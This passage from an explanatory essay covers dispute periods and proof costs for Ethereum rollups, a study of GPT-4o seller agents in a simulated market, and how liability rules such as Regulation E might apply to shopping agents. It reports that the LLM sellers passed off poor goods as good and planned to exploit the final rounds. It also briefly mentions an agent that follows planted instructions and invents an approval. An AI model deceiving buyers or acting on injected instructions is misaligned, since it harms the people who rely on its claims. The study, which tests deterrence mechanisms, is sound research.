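Arbitrum is an optimistic rollup on Ethereum. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a guide to its dispute system, anyone can challenge a result within 6.4 days. The dispute process narrows the disagreement to one step, which Ethereum then checks. Because the software is deterministic, only one history is correct, and anyone who defends it wins the dispute.

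The delay is long mainly because an attacker might keep challenges off the chain. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, considers a dispute of about 70 moves, 35 of them by honest parties. If each side has seven days in total, an attacker who controls what enters Ethereum's blocks could use up the honest side's time by delaying each of its moves by about five hours. *Stage 1 update*, from the rollup assessment site L2BEAT, concludes that five days is enough against weaker attacks, allowing one day for economic attacks and four for network delays. It keeps a seven-day minimum for the site's strictest grade.

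Waiting costs money even when nobody cheats. If a business borrows at 5 percent a year, a seven-day hold on 100,000 dollars costs it about 96 dollars in interest. The shop could similarly announce each refund and pay it a week later unless someone objects, but customers would have to wait and somebody would have to review the announced refunds.

Proofs used to be too slow and expensive to compete on these terms, but they have quickly become faster and cheaper. Ethproofs (2025), which tracks proofs of Ethereum's blocks, reports that the average cost per block fell from $1.69 in January 2025 to less than 4 cents in December, and the average time fell from almost 17 minutes to about 16 seconds. At 4 cents per block, proving a block of 200 transactions costs a fiftieth of a cent per transaction. BlockEden.xyz's *Cysic Venus Open-Sources the ZK Proving Stack Making Ethereum Real-Time Verification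 Economical* (2026) gives a best case of about 2 cents per block, but it is a company blog post and doesn't describe an independent test. A rollup's costs depend on its transactions and its proof system.

The cheap proofs still need substantial equipment. The Ethereum Foundation's *realtime proving* (2025) limited the hardware to $100,000 and its power use to 10 kilowatts, roughly what a home can supply. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that the full target was to prove 99 percent of blocks within 10 seconds, and that in December 2025 the foundation considered the speed target met.

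Security was less settled. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkevm security foundations* (2025) warns that an attacker who could forge a proof could create money from nothing or steal funds. It sets a target of 128 bits of security, meaning that forging a proof should take about 2<sup>128</sup> operations. Optimistic rollups depend on somebody watching for false results, but in a validity rollup, a flaw in the proof system could let one through no matter how many people are watching.

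### A market where buyers can challenge sellers

When a claim concerns goods, the person who receives them can often check it with the least effort. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, using a simulated market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o. A good product cost the seller $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. Buyers couldn't see the quality until they had paid, so a seller who passed off a poor product as good made $6 instead of the $4 from selling a good one.

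In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant. The deposit was 8 dollars for a product advertised as good. A buyer could pay 1 dollar to challenge the claim and received the deposit if the product was poor. A seller who lost a challenge made a net loss of 2 dollars on the sale.

Cheating on a product with a warrant earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, where *p* is now the chance that the buyer challenges. If *p* is above 25 percent, cheating earns less than the honest profit of 4 dollars. A challenge costs the buyer 1 dollar and wins 8 if the claim is false, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a false claim is above one in eight. Buyers in the simulation didn't have to estimate that chance, because they learned the quality for certain after the purchase.

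Each version ran five times, with ten rounds of trading per run. With ratings alone, an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales were counterfeit, or about 13 percent. With warrants, 14 out of 462 were, or 3 percent. Sellers' total profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625 dollars, and buyers also did better. Ratings were weakest near the end because a bad rating no longer matters after the last round, while a warrant still costs a dishonest seller money in that round. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans in the market without warrants, every seller intended to exploit the final rounds.

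The researchers then sent sellers messages about financial trouble. Warrants kept counterfeit sales at or near zero when the messages described higher platform fees or debts. When the messages described a price war, counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. The platform set all prices, so sellers could not respond by cutting them. A scheme that should make cheating unprofitable may therefore fail to stop a language model that doesn't base its choices on expected profit.

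Lei and colleagues treat their results as directional because they ran few trials with one model, which newer models have since replaced. Enforcement was also easy in their market because every challenge ended in the right verdict and the deposit could always be collected. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale, so a seller could have avoided the penalty by leaving warrants off its false claims. Buyers could have prevented this by refusing expensive products without warrants. A shop that accepts claims from agents could similarly refuse large requests without a deposit.

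### How liability changes who checks

The 99-dollar threshold applies when B bears the whole loss. If B bears only a share *s*, it gains *spdL* from checking, and its threshold rises to 99/*s* dollars. If B bears half the loss, it checks only when *L* exceeds about 198 dollars.

Splitting a loss can therefore leave nobody with a reason to check. Suppose a bad refund would cost 150 dollars, B and A's operator would each bear half, and either could run the check on the same terms. The check would save more than it costs, but neither party would gain by paying for it alone. To solve this, they could agree to share the cost of the check, or one of them could accept the whole loss.

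It makes sense to put the loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply. If A's operator promises to repay every bad refund, B has little reason to check its ledger, even though B can see earlier refunds and the operator can't. If B bears every loss, the operator has little reason to protect A from planted instructions. A contract could assign losses by cause, so that B pays when its own records would have revealed the problem and the operator pays when A invented an approval. The parties would then need records to determine which case applies.

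Payment law already divides losses in this way. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning about it is liable for at most 50 dollars of unauthorized transfers. Later reporting raises the limit to 500 dollars. If an unauthorized transfer appears on a statement and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days, the customer can be liable without limit for later transfers that a report would have prevented. The bank generally bears the rest. This gives the bank a reason to look for suspicious transfers and the customer a reason to read statements and report problems quickly.

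This rule is hard to apply to agents. A transfer generally counts as authorized if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use the account. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so it is arguable whether a purchase counts as authorized when a customer gives a password to a shopping agent and the agent buys the wrong thing. If it does, the customer bears the loss and has a reason to set tight limits, but may not see each payment before it goes through. If it doesn't, the bank bears most of the loss, though it sees only the payment and not what the customer asked for. A signed payment mandate could give the bank that information.

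Liability also deters a party only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose A's operator would owe 45,000 dollars for a fraudulent request but has only 5,000 dollars in assets. B would have to check 56 percent of requests instead of 11 percent. B can avoid relying on a later claim by collecting the deposit first or by requiring an insurer to cover the operator's liability. The insurer would then have its own reason to find out how carefully the operator runs A.
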